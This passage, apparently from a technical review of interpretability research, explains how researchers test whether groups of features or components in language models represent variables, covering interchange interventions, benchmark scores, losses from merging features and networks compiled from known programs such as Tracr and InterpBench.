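1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial model) / (all inputs).

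The method assigns inputs by building a graph for each candidate algorithm, with every input as a node. The edge between two inputs has a weight of 1 if the swap works in both directions, 0.5 if it works in one, and 0 if it works in neither. Inputs are added to a set one at a time, starting with the best connected, as long as the average edge weight stays at or above a chosen threshold. The algorithm with the largest set keeps those inputs, and the procedure repeats with the rest. In an example with eight inputs and a threshold of 0.4, one algorithm takes five inputs with an accuracy of 0.45. The other three go to the trivial model, so the strength is about 62 per cent.

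The gains from combining algorithms were clearest on a second task, in which GPT-2 small evaluates logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". The task has 64 possible inputs and two natural solutions. The network could work from the inside outwards, or first move the outer "not" inside, which turns this example into "X or not Y". At layer 10, with a threshold of 100 per cent, single algorithms covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75 per cent and another 88 per cent. On the addition task, combinations at layer 7 also covered more inputs than single algorithms at thresholds of 90 per cent and above.

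At a threshold of 80 per cent, every single algorithm covered all 64 logical expressions. The output can only be true or false, so even a wrong hypothesis will often predict it correctly, and 80 per cent is too low to distinguish the candidates. A moderately high score can therefore mislead someone who tests only one algorithm into concluding that the network uses it.

The procedure for building a combined model assigns an input to an algorithm because its swaps succeeded, so it produces a list of inputs without a rule for when the network uses each algorithm. Faithfulness counts only swaps between inputs in the same set, and the same swaps are used to select the inputs and to score them. The extra coverage could therefore reflect real stages of the computation, or a search that picked out the inputs on which an imperfect match happened to work. Finding the same division in a second network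 trained on the task would help distinguish these explanations.

### How well variables fit language models

*MIB* makes such results comparable by fixing the models, the algorithms and the pairs of inputs. One part of the benchmark scores methods for finding circuits. In the other, researchers submit a group for a given variable, specified by a map that re-expresses an activation vector, the map's inverse, and the dimensions that carry the variable. The score is interchange intervention accuracy on a private test set.

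One of its algorithms is the schoolbook method for adding two-digit numbers, where the variable is whether to carry a one. Suppose the base is 13 + 25, which doesn't need a carry, and the source is 17 + 25, which does. Putting the source's value of the variable into the base should change the base's answer from 38 to 48. Other variables include the country of a city, which researchers should be able to change separately from its continent and language, and the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice list.

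*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on the benchmark, along with the baselines. The table shows some of the scores for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent. Each cell gives the average over layers, then the score at the best layer. A dash means that nobody submitted a result.

| What the method swaps | Country of a city | Carry | Place of the right answer |
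|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation vector | 47 / 53 | 35 / 45 | 46 / 68 |
| A selection of its dimensions | 53 / 59 | 47 / 58 | 66 / 73 |
| A selection of sparse autoencoder features | 50 / 57 | 38 / 55 | 58 / 65 |
| Directions learned by DAS | 58 / 64 | 54 / 65 | 77 / 91 |
| DAS, trained with a simple nonlinear function | 70 / 79 | 53 / 65 | – |
| DAS, trained with a small neural network | 70 / 78 | – | 81 / 94 |

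Learned directions outperformed every method that selects from existing units. Sparse autoencoder features did slightly worse than the raw dimensions of the vector, which is surprising because their purpose is to separate concepts. Supernodes usually consist of transcoder features, so the result doesn't apply to them directly, but it casts doubt on the assumption that such features are natural building blocks for variables.

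The last two rows come from the only team that entered this part of the competition. Both of its methods extend DAS and apply nonlinear functions during training. They improved the score for the country a city is in by 12 percentage points on average. The more flexible version did about as well as the simpler one. Arad and colleagues caution that flexible maps can find variables the model doesn't contain, and say the results need further checks.

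The best methods reached only 65 per cent for the carry. On Gemma-2-2B, none got above 44 per cent, and swapping the whole vector achieved 35 per cent. The methods may have failed to find the variable, or the models may not add by carrying. A model that adds along parallel paths, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, might have no single place where it stores a carry. A low score doesn't show which explanation is right, but a high score, such as the 94 per cent reached at the best layer for the multiple-choice variable, is at least evidence that some group of components represents the variable.

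### How a variable differs from a supernode

A supernode has a label and a level of activity, but usually no defined set of values. The "Texas" supernode, for instance, covers only one value of the variable "the state containing the city". To test the variable, researchers would need one group of components that covers all the states and a map from the group's activity patterns to states. They would then swap the group's activity between prompts about many cities and count how often the model names the capital of the state containing the source prompt's city.

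The experiments that swapped one state's supernodes for another's come close to interchange interventions, but Lindsey and colleagues and Birardi and Paulo chose how strongly to activate the new features. In an interchange intervention, the components take the values they have on the source prompt. A success at 20 times the normal activity, Birardi and Paulo's default, shows that the features can push the model towards an answer, but not that their ordinary values carry the state. Their success rates are therefore not comparable with the accuracies in the table.

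Some supernodes might count as variables with two values. "Say a capital", for instance, could be on or off, but the published diagrams give no threshold between the two. The position signal in the indirect-object circuit is a stronger candidate, because it has two values and Wang and colleagues tested it by swapping one for the other.

Supernodes have the advantage that researchers don't need to propose an algorithm first. Someone who tested only the hypothesis "city, then state, then capital" would find that some swaps failed because of the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, but the failures wouldn't reveal the cause. The shortcut is visible in the attribution graph.

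## How much fidelity does grouping give up?

A supernode diagram can reveal a shortcut that nobody had hypothesised, but it leaves out most of what the model did on the prompt. To make one, researchers replace the model's neurons with features that only approximate them, prune most of the features, and merge the rest. Each step loses information. Published figures mostly cover the losses from replacement and pruning. Researchers have seldom measured the loss from merging alone, although merging is the step that creates the groups.

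### The cost of using features

Ameisen and colleagues tested how well transcoder features can replace a model's MLPs by running a version of their 18-layer model in which the features supply every MLP output. With their largest transcoder for this model, which has 10 million features, the most likely next token matched the original model's on about half of the test prompts. The prompts were harder than ordinary text, because the researchers kept only those that the original model completes correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. Errors also build up in this test, because earlier layers have already distorted the input to each later layer.

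An attribution graph avoids the build-up by adding error nodes, which make the output exact on the prompt the graph was built for. The loss then appears as influence from these nodes, which nobody can interpret. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software written in scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal features got their input.

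They also disturbed the substitute model and the original in the same way, with the error nodes and attention patterns held fixed, and compared the changes in later activations. One layer later, the two models' changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalized squared error of about 0.4, where 0 is a perfect match. The discrepancies grew over the following layers, and the size of the changes became inaccurate much faster than their direction. Larger transcoders, which reproduce the original's outputs better, predicted direction slightly worse and size considerably worse.

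### Completeness and replacement scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph's computation runs through interpretable nodes. Both use the rescaled edges from pruning and count pruned nodes as errors. The replacement score is the share of the prompt tokens' influence on the output that passes only through kept features. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from kept nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output.

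Suppose the output gets 0.8 of its input from a feature and 0.2 from an error node, and the feature gets half of its input from a token and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.8, so the score is

(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8) = 0.67.

Completeness counts each step that features explain, whereas replacement counts only whole paths that are free of errors. Longer chains therefore lower the replacement score. If features explain 80 per cent of the input at every step, 64 per cent remains after two steps and 41 per cent after four. Ameisen and colleagues compared two transcoders with 10 million features each on a sentence from a patent text. The cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, and the per-layer version scored 0.78 and 0.37. Cross-layer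 graphs generally have shorter paths, which probably explains much of the difference in replacement.

The same scores also measure the effect of pruning, which can generally remove about nine nodes in ten while reducing completeness by about 20 per cent. The table shows the trade-off for the prompt about the "International Advanced Security Group".

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
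|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Reducing the circuit from 236 nodes to 137 lowers fidelity by 0.04, but going from 55 to 27 lowers it by 0.12. Each node that remains late in the process carries more of the computation, so a diagram with a dozen boxes is in the range where fidelity falls steeply as nodes are removed, unless each box stands for many features.

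Birardi and Paulo report both scores for the Dallas prompt on Gemma-2-2B. Their pipeline names features by their responses to extra prompts and groups 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight supernodes. These 458 features score 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement. The human-made version on Neuronpedia has 21 features in five supernodes and scores 0.70 and 0.30.

Neither score depends on how the features are grouped. Under Birardi and Paulo's definitions, the scores depend only on whether each feature belongs to a group, so putting all 458 features into one supernode, or each into its own, would still give 0.83 and 0.53. The automatic version scores higher because it keeps about 22 times as many features, and the scores don't measure what was lost by merging them.

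The scores are also a poor guide to what the groups can do. In the entity swaps, the automatic and human groups did about equally well, despite the large gap in replacement. Sets of the most influential features rarely succeeded, although they carried 1.09 to 2.93 times as much influence per swap as the automatic groups. The groups had the advantage of more attempts per swap, though.

The random control never succeeded, so it matters which features the experimenters amplify. But none of these comparisons measures how much fidelity the groups lose compared with the ungrouped features. Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how much of the model's behaviour their published diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out some necessary features on purpose. They suggest future work could compare families of prompts and leave out the features present in all of them.

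### What merging loses

Suppose two features have activations a and b, a diagram records only their total, a + b, and a later node receives 2a + b. If the activations are 3 and 1, the node receives 7. If they are 1 and 3, it receives 5. The total is 4 in both cases, so no rule based only on the total can predict both values correctly. The best compromise, 6, is wrong by 1 in each case.

The node's input can be split into a part that the total determines and a part that it doesn't:

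2a + b = 1.5 × (a + b) + 0.5 × (a − b).

For any two weights w₁ and w₂, the same split is

w₁a + w₂b = ½(w₁ + w₂)(a + b) + ½(w₁ − w₂)(a − b).

Merging discards the last term, which is zero if both features have the same weight into the node or if their activations are always equal. Merging also loses nothing if the activations always keep the same ratio, because their total then determines both. Features that analysts group because they are active on the same word may come close to a constant ratio, which could be why diagrams work as well as they do.

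On a single prompt, the merged edge is still exact, because the edges of 6 and 1 add up to the 7 that the node receives. Errors can appear when someone uses the diagram to predict what happens under other conditions. If a group with a total activity of 4 contributes 7, a reader might expect 1.75 per unit of activity, and so predict 7 again on the prompt where the total is also 4 but the node receives 5.

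The usual test of a supernode can't detect this loss, because researchers multiply every member's activation by the same factor, which keeps the ratio between members unchanged. Halving both features gives 1.5 and 0.5, and the node receives 3.5, exactly as the merged edge predicts. Any factor gives the same agreement for the direct effect. The loss appears if an intervention elsewhere in the network changes the members unequally. If suppressing an earlier group switches off the first feature and leaves the second alone, the total falls from 4 to 1. That is 25 per cent of its original value, so the merged edge predicts an input of 1.75, but the node receives 1.

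A different summary can remove the loss. Recording 2a + b instead of a + b always gives the right input to this node. But if another node's input is a + 2b, the new summary doesn't determine it. Activations of 3 and 1 and activations of 2 and 3 both give 2a + b = 7, while the second node receives 5 in the first case and 8 in the second. Getting both nodes right takes two numbers, the same as recording the features separately. When inputs are weighted sums, a group must keep as many values as there are linearly independent sets of weights that later nodes apply to its members. One value can summarize a group of 26 features without loss if every later node weights them in the same proportions, but the group may need up to 26 values if each later node weights them differently.

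### Edges of opposite sign

Grouping loses the most fidelity when members of a group push a later node in opposite directions. For example, if a later node's input is 5a − 4b, where a and b are the activations of two grouped nodes, and both activations are 1, the separate edges are +5 and −4 but the merged edge is only +1.

The merged edge can even change sign while the group's total activation stays the same. Activations of 2 and 1 produce 10 − 4 = 6, while activations of 1 and 2, which also total 3, produce 5 − 8 = −3. A diagram of the first prompt would show the group exciting the node, and a diagram of the second would show it inhibiting the node.

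Taking absolute values before adding the edges prevents cancellation, but the total no longer shows which way the node moves. With both activations at 1, the absolute values would add up to 9, while the signed edges would add up to 1. The completeness and replacement scores use absolute values, so they count two features that nearly cancel as a strong influence. Neither the signed nor the unsigned total shows that the members have opposing effects.

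Researchers usually put features with opposite effects on the output in separate groups, as Arora and colleagues and Patel and colleagues do in their automatic pipelines. This protects the edges to the output better than the edges between groups, because two features that both promote "Austin" could still have opposite effects on a node in the middle of the graph.

### When merging loses nothing

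Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, state a general condition for merging without loss. They build high-level models by clustering variables into groups and clustering the joint values of each group into classes, each of which becomes one value of the high-level variable. For example, they merge the carbohydrate, fat and protein in a dish into one variable, calories, and treat any two combinations with the same number of calories as the same value. They allow only groupings that leave no loops between the groups.

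The condition, which they call the abstract invariance condition, requires that low-level states with the same high-level value also have the same effects, as far as the high-level model can describe them. Let τ be the map from low-level states to high-level values, τ_i its part for group i, and f_i the rule that computes the members of group i. Then, for any two states v₁ and v₂ with τ(v₁) = τ(v₂), every group i and every setting u of the background factors,

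τ_i(f_i(v₁, u)) = τ_i(f_i(v₂, u)).

In the two-feature example, the states (3, 1) and (1, 3) have the same total but send 7 and 5 to the later node, so the condition fails. It would hold for this pair if the diagram recorded only whether the later node receives more than 4, because both states do that. So whether merging is lossless depends on how finely researchers describe the result. For example, a grouping may predict the model's top token correctly but get the probabilities wrong.

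Xia and Bareinboim illustrate a failure with two forms of cholesterol, HDL, which lowers the risk of heart disease, and LDL, which raises it. In their simplified model, each is either high or low. If LDL is high and HDL is low, the probability of heart disease is 0.9, and in the opposite case it is 0.1. Adding them up as "total cholesterol" puts these two cases into the same class, so no model that uses only the total can give both probabilities. Using LDL minus HDL as the high-level variable separates them. It merges only "both high" and "both low", which have the same risk of 0.1, so it loses no information about the risk.

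The group has the same members both times, and only the summary differs. Researchers could likewise keep a supernode with opposing members together by subtracting one kind from the other in its summary. The usual total activation would be the wrong summary for it.

Xia and Bareinboim prove that a high-level model can match a low-level one on every observation, intervention and counterfactual question only if the low-level model, or one equivalent to it on all such questions, meets the condition. Even when a faithful high-level model is possible, researchers can still choose the wrong one. In another example, a cancer drug takes two doses and helps only wealthy patients, who are also more likely to take both. Among patients who take both doses, 85 per cent recover, but 50 per cent would recover if everyone had to take both. Xia and Bareinboim merge the two doses into one variable, "treated",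 and leave out wealth. With these groups, they construct one model that matches every observed frequency but wrongly predicts that 85 per cent would recover if everyone were treated, and another that correctly predicts 50 per cent.

They also show that a high-level model fitted only to observations will almost never be right about interventions unless researchers add assumptions about the causal structure. Accuracy on ordinary prompts is therefore weak evidence that a grouped description will correctly predict the effect of an ablation, even if the groups are suitable.

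### Working with a lossy group

Real networks are unlikely to meet the condition exactly, and researchers who compress thousands of features may accept some loss. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) extends the theory to this case. When several low-level interventions correspond to the same high-level one, the paper treats the high-level intervention as a random choice among the low-level ones, weighted by how often each would occur in the circumstances.

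Their example has two insurance companies and three plans. Claims succeed 90 per cent of the time under the first and third plans and 10 per cent of the time under the second. The first two plans are cheap, so an analyst merges them into a single category. "Put this customer on a cheap plan" now has no definite effect, since it could mean either plan. Customers of the first company who have a cheap plan have the good one 80 per cent of the time, and customers of the second company 20 per cent of the time. For the first company, the effect of a cheap plan is

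0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74,

and for the second it is 0.26. Both averages are correct, but neither describes any individual plan.

The merger also changes the causal graph. In the original model, the company affects the claim only through the plan. After the merger, the company affects the claim even when the category "cheap" is fixed, because it influences which cheap plan the customer is likely to have. The high-level graph therefore needs a direct arrow from the company to the claim. Xia and Bareinboim show that a graph without such arrows can imply relationships that don't hold, and they give rules for adding the missing ones.

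The same could happen with features. Suppose questions about cities usually produce activations of 3 and 1 in two features, and questions about rivers produce 1 and 3. A diagram that records only the total, which is 4 in both cases, would need an arrow from the type of question to the later node, even if the type of question affects that node only through the two features. So an unexplained direct edge in a merged diagram could come from the merging itself. The published attribution graphs don't have this particular problem, because researchers add up edges computed before merging. It would arise if someone estimated the connections between supernodes from how their totals vary over many prompts.

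### Comparing a group with its members

A direct way to study merging is to ablate a group's members one at a time and then all together. If the members act independently, the joint effect should equal the sum of the individual effects. A smaller joint effect suggests that their functions overlap, and a larger one suggests that they can compensate for each other.

Bushnaq and colleagues' experiment with closing angled brackets provides the numbers for such a comparison, although they removed subcomponents of the weights and not features. The probability of ">" fell from 54.7 per cent to 15.8 or 24.3 per cent when they removed one of two subcomponents, and to 4.6 per cent when they removed both. The individual losses of 38.9 and 30.4 percentage points add up to 69.3, but the joint loss is only 50.1, so the two parts seem to overlap. If each removal instead cut the probability by the same factor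 whether or not the other part was present, removing both would leave 7.0 per cent. The actual figure is lower, so on this scale the two parts seem to partly compensate for each other's removal. Because the conclusion depends on whether one adds the losses or multiplies the factors, researchers need to choose the scale before they run the test.

Ablation can also make a useful group seem unimportant. Ameisen and colleagues point out that several mechanisms often contribute in parallel, so a mechanism can matter without being strictly necessary. In an extreme case, other heads took over when Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small.

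Ameisen and colleagues measured how well a graph predicts the effects of ablating single features. They ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and recorded the activations of the features downstream. The rank correlation between the influence predicted by the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They ignored the direction of the effects because their influence measure has no sign. Repeating the measurement with supernodes would directly estimate how much fidelity merging loses, but for supernodes they report only the results of individual case studies.

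### Swapping states that should be equivalent

Causal scrubbing tests a grouping more directly. The researcher specifies which internal states the interpretation treats as equivalent. They then replace an activation with its value on another input, chosen at random from those that should make no difference, and check whether the model behaves as before. Ameisen and colleagues describe causal scrubbing as a kind of ablation that should preserve behaviour, and list it as an early principled method for evaluating interpretations.

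In the two-feature example, causal scrubbing would test the hypothesis that only the total matters. A researcher would take a prompt with activations of 3 and 1, find another with the same total, such as 1 and 3, and insert the second pair into the first run. The later node's input would fall from 7 to 5, so the hypothesis is wrong if that difference affects the output. Causal scrubbing keeps the variable's value the same and checks that the output doesn't change, whereas an interchange intervention usually inserts a different value and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Causal scrubbing is therefore close to testing the invariance condition on real inputs.

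Averages can hide a failure. Swapping the two prompts' activations in both directions changes one input from 7 to 5 and the other from 5 to 7, so the average stays at 6. Scoring the size of the change for each prompt would give 2 and reveal the problem. The test is also easy to pass with a very detailed hypothesis. If every state is in its own class, there is nothing to swap, so the description is perfectly faithful but no shorter than the network. A causal scrubbing score therefore means little without the number of classes.

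To test whether two states of a supernode with the same total have the same effect, we need many prompts on which that supernode is active. A graph of a single prompt can't supply both states. The ablations and swaps that accompany the three automatic pipelines show only whether a group has an effect.

### How the score depends on the test

A fidelity score depends on how the ablation is done as well as on the circuit or grouping being tested. Miller and colleagues (2024), cited by Ameisen and colleagues, found that faithfulness measures were highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation method. Later studies of circuits show how large these effects can be.

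In Nainani and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 small, the indirect-object circuit keeps 90 per cent of the full model's logit difference on the standard prompts. On prompts that mention the indirect object three times, the same circuit reaches 258 per cent, because mean ablation removes paths that would have reduced that difference. A figure near 100 per cent could therefore result from two errors that cancel, if the circuit lacks some helpful parts and the ablation removes some harmful ones.

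Fidelity scores also depend on the unit that researchers keep or remove. Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits scored much higher when they kept every outgoing edge of the selected components than when they kept only the selected edges. Supernodes are coarser than components in one respect, because keeping or removing a whole group also keeps or removes every connection of every member. Tests of whole groups therefore probably give more favourable results than tests of the individual edges in those groups.

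The results of Birardi and Paulo's swaps also depended on how strongly a group was amplified. The usual factor for steering a single feature was 20, but the factors that worked for groups clustered around 2.4 and 6.9. A weaker factor could leave the original answer in place, and a stronger one could disrupt the rest of the text. Testing at one fixed strength would therefore not compare groups of different sizes fairly.

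The other choice is how to measure success. Birardi and Paulo measured both the share of swaps in which the target answer appeared and the target's largest lead over the strongest competing answer at any point in the continuation. The table gives the average lead in logits and the success rate for their supernodes and for random sets of features.

| Domain | Supernodes: lead | Supernodes: success | Random sets: lead | Random sets: success |
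|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | +6.15 | 72.8% | −1.23 | 0.7% |
| Books | +10.38 | 77.8% | +0.19 | 0.0% |
| Products | +5.42 | 41.7% | +1.17 | 7.6% |
| Paintings | +3.45 | 18.9% | +1.27 | 1.1% |

Random features would seem to work in three of the four domains if judged only by whether the lead is positive, even though they almost never changed the answer to the target. The lead compares the target only with other answers in the same dataset, so the target can be ahead of them while the model gives an answer outside the dataset. The supernodes beat the random sets on both measures, but the size of their advantage depends on the measure. For paintings, the supernodes seem to favour the right painter usually when judged by the lead, but seem to fail usually when judged by the success rate.

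### Fidelity and the number of groups

No study seems to have plotted fidelity against the number of groups while keeping the features the same. Ameisen and colleagues' pruning results are the closest equivalent, but they show the effect of dropping nodes rather than grouping them. Arora and colleagues compared 16 clusters with 64, but on how compact and balanced the clusters are. Neither result shows how much fidelity falls when, say, 64 groups are reduced to 8.

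The experiment would be feasible on the questions about state capitals, which all three automatic pipelines have used:

1. Choose one model, one transcoder and a fixed set of features, then divide the prompts into one set for building groups and another for testing them. Because the features stay the same, completeness and replacement do too.
2. Divide the features into many groups, then into progressively fewer, until only one remains. Do this with each pipeline, and also with random groups of the same sizes.
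3. Estimate the connections between the group totals on the first set of prompts.
4. On the test prompts, change some members of a group and leave others alone, since changing them all by the same factor can't reveal the loss. Predict the effect on the other groups and on the answer.
5. Compare the predictions with what the model does, and with the predictions of the ungrouped graph.

The ungrouped graph's error would show how much inaccuracy comes from the features and from pruning, and any additional error would come from merging. If a pipeline's error stayed low from several hundred groups down to about ten and then rose sharply, ten groups would be a sensible size for a diagram of this task. If the error rose steadily, researchers would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter diagram. Comparison with random groups is needed because larger groups of any kind will usually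 predict worse. A pipeline adds something only to the extent that its error is lower than that of the random groups.

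## Do grouping methods recover the algorithm when it is known in advance?

Comparing groups with the ungrouped graph would show how much accuracy merging loses, but not whether the groups match the steps the network carries out, because two different groupings could predict the output equally well. To tell which grouping is right, researchers need a network whose steps they already know.

The usual substitute for a known algorithm is a circuit that people found by hand. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, tested a method for finding a circuit's attention heads against the hand-found indirect-object, greater-than and docstring circuits. They trained a small sparse autoencoder on head outputs from ten prompts, half of them altered so that they had no right answer. They reduced each head's output on a prompt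 to the index of its most active feature, and scored the head by the share of its indices that occur only on the unaltered prompts. Their method matched the hand-found circuits better than three older methods, except on the edges of the docstring circuit, where ACDC did better.

But the hand-made circuits may be wrong. O'Neill and Bui's indirect-object circuit has 40 heads and an average logit difference of 3.62, close to the 3.55 of the whole model, GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues' hand-made circuit has 26 heads and reaches 4.11 in the same test. The circuit scored as partly wrong is therefore closer to the model on this measure than the one treated as correct, though it also has more heads.

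Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, found a similar problem when they replaced the components of GPT-2 small one at a time with their values on another prompt. Replacing a component in Wang and colleagues' circuit changed the answer 2.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 0.9 per cent for the other components, but some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Replacing the first MLP layer, which Wang and colleagues did not study, changed the answer 99.9 per cent of the time.

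### From a program to weights

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by starting from the algorithm and building a network that runs it. RASP, which Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a small programming language whose operations roughly match the parts of a transformer. Its variables are sequences with one value for each token. An elementwise operation computes a new value at each position from the existing values at that position, much as an MLP layer does. A select operation marks which positions each position draws on, like an attention pattern. An aggregate operation then averages a variable over the marked positions, as an attention head does.

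*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It represents the program as a graph, works out which values each variable can take, and builds an MLP block or an attention head for each operation. It then assigns these blocks to layers in an order that follows the graph's dependencies. Each variable gets directions in the residual stream that no other variable uses. A categorical variable gets one direction per category, and a numerical variable gets a single direction along which the activation equals its value.

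### The running fraction of a token

Lindner and colleagues' main example computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The program has three lines:

1. `is_x` is 1 wherever the token is "x" and 0 elsewhere.
2. `prevs` marks, for each position, that position and all earlier ones.
3. `frac_prevs` averages `is_x` over the positions that `prevs` marks.

For the input "x a c x", `is_x` is 1, 0, 0, 1 and `frac_prevs` is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

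The compiled network has two attention layers and two MLP layers, and its residual stream holds 14 numbers at each position. Twelve of these represent the input, and the other two hold the program's numerical variables. The first attention layer and the last MLP layer do nothing, because the architecture requires alternating layers and the program needs only one of each.

| Part of the program | Component that computes it | Where the result goes |
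|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | First MLP layer | Its own direction in the residual stream |
| `prevs` | Attention pattern of the head in the second attention layer | Used inside the head only |
| `frac_prevs` | Output of the same head | Its own direction in the residual stream |

The correct grouping therefore puts the first MLP layer and the working head in separate groups and leaves out the two idle layers. Swapping values between inputs confirms that the two groups are different variables. In "a a c x", both `is_x` and `frac_prevs` are 0 at the first position. Putting that 0 into `is_x` at the first position of "x a c x" changes every later average, so the output becomes 0, 0, 0, 1/4. Putting it into `frac_prevs` instead changes only the first output, giving 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. A description that merged the MLP layer and the head into one variable could predict the normal output for every input,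 but not both swap results.

### Why compiled networks are an easy test

Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Each variable in a compiled network lines up with its own coordinates, so the network is easy to interpret from its activations alone. RASP's attention patterns either include a position or leave it out, and its programs can't slightly raise the probability of some tokens, as circuits in language models often do. Gupta and colleagues add that most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero and that none of its features are in superposition. They compared the distributions of weights in one MLP layer of three networks that compute the running fraction. On a measure that is 0 for identical distributions, the distance from an ordinarily trained network was 6.87 for the compiled network and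 0.16 for a network trained by their own method.

A perfect score on compiled networks would therefore be weak evidence for a method based on sparse autoencoders, because such a method is supposed to separate variables that share directions, and Tracr has already separated them. Compiled networks also seem to be easier for other kinds of methods. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on compiled networks and on their own more realistic ones. ACDC found the components at least as well in the compiled version for almost every program, and the edges at least as well for all but five.

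Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by training a single matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions, leaving all other weights unchanged. The running-fraction network worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. In a version with 8 dimensions, the matrix discarded irrelevant tokens, and the direction for `is_x` overlapped with the one for the input token "x". These two carry nearly the same information, so a method that groups features by similar directions or joint activity could easily merge the variable with its own input.

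Compression can also change how a network stores a variable. Lindner and colleagues compressed a network compiled from a program that sorts numbers. The program first computes the position each number should move to. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the compiled network. They traced the difference to how the target position is stored. The compiled network has one direction for each possible position, whereas the compressed one seems to store the position as an amount along a single direction. The alignment map from the compiled network would then be wrong for the compressed one, even if both follow the same program.

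### Training a network to follow a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues instead train new transformers to follow the compiled ones. Their benchmark, InterpBench, contains 86 small networks, 85 based on RASP programs and one on a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. Of the RASP programs, 59 come from TracrBench, a collection that Thurnherr and Scheurer generated with language models in 2024.

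For each program, the compiled network serves as the algorithm, and its working parts are assigned to parts of a new network. Each working head goes to a randomly chosen head in the same layer, and each working MLP layer goes to the MLP layer at the same depth. The new network has up to four heads per layer, so some heads have no role.

Strict interchange intervention training then combines three losses. The first is an ordinary one that rewards correct outputs. The other two use interchange interventions. Let b be the base input, s the source input, A the algorithm and N the network. Let Π(V) be the components assigned to a variable V, and write A(b; V ← s) for the algorithm's output on b when V takes its value from s. The interchange loss is

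Σ Loss(A(b; V ← s), N(b; Π(V) ← s)),

which is small if swapping a variable has the same effect in both models. The strictness loss is

Σ Loss(y_b, N(b; U ← s)),

where U is a component with no assigned variable and y_b is the correct output for b. It is small if swapping unassigned components doesn't affect the answer. Both sums run over pairs of inputs.

Without the strictness loss, a network can satisfy the first two losses while unassigned components still affect the output. Suppose the algorithm computes 3x + 2 and the network adds the outputs of three nodes, only the first of which has an assigned variable. The first node could compute 3x + 2, the second x and the third −x. The output is right on every input, and swapping the first node always has the predicted effect, because the other two cancel. But if the base input is 1 and the source input is 4, swapping only the second node changes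 the output from 5 to 8. The strictness loss penalizes this change, so training pushes the network to stop using the two extra nodes.

For the models they added later, Gupta and colleagues swapped a random subset of the unassigned components at once, half of them on average. Swapping them one at a time can allow backup behaviour, in which an unassigned component becomes active during training to compensate for a change elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition uses random ablations for a similar reason.

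Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 networks in their main evaluation until both kinds of swap worked every time on validation data. Without the strictness loss, components outside the circuit often affected the output. With it, swapping any one of them changed the answer at most 9 per cent of the time, and never for most programs.

The training constrains what happens under swaps, but an unassigned component can still contribute a constant amount that the rest of the network relies on. When Gupta and colleagues set single components to zero, some outside the circuit had large effects. When they replaced all components outside the circuit with their averages at once, only 7 of the 16 networks kept more than 90 per cent accuracy. The running-fraction network was never within 0.05 of the right value. It was within 0.25 on 84 per cent of outputs, but that is a loose standard for a number between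 0 and 1. Gupta and colleagues note that changing so many components can push activations outside their normal range. So a circuit that is correct by construction, as far as swaps can show, can still do badly on a common fidelity test.

### How well methods find the known circuits

Gupta and colleagues scored ACDC and four other methods on their 16 main networks. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all edges at once, and a variant averages the gradients over several points between two inputs. Subnetwork probing learns which components of the network to keep, and a variant learns which edges to keep. The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a method ranks a random edge from the circuit above a random edge from outside it. Chance gives 0.5.

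ACDC did best overall, but its lead over attribution patching with averaged gradients was not statistically significant. It clearly beat the component version of subnetwork probing, and a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from that method 74 per cent of the time. An earlier comparison, based mostly on hand-made circuits, had found these two methods about equally good, so testing on a known circuit revealed a difference that did not show up in the earlier one. The models' gradients were very small, perhaps because Gupta and colleagues had trained them to near perfection. This could put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage that they wouldn't have on ordinary networks.

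In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on known circuits to predict which edges belong to the circuit of an unseen network. To get more examples, they applied strict interchange intervention training to 30 more TracrBench programs, but only 8 gave usable networks. In 21 cases the trained network failed to reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and one program took too long to compile. The remaining programs are probably the easiest to train.

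InterpBench also contains many duplicate circuits. Tan and colleagues removed 48 of its 86 networks because their circuits were the same as those of 8 others, at the level of detail the benchmark scores. Many of the programs apply one function to each element, such as adding one or taking a square root, so they may need only a single MLP layer. After further exclusions, 25 networks remained for training and 16 for testing.

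The table gives the results on the 16 test networks. For precision and recall, each method could choose at most as many edges as the circuit contains. Precision is the share of the method's chosen edges that belong to the circuit, and recall is the share of the circuit's edges that the method chose. The last column measures how much of the network's behaviour the chosen edges preserve over a range of circuit sizes (higher is better). It gives averages, and the other columns give medians.

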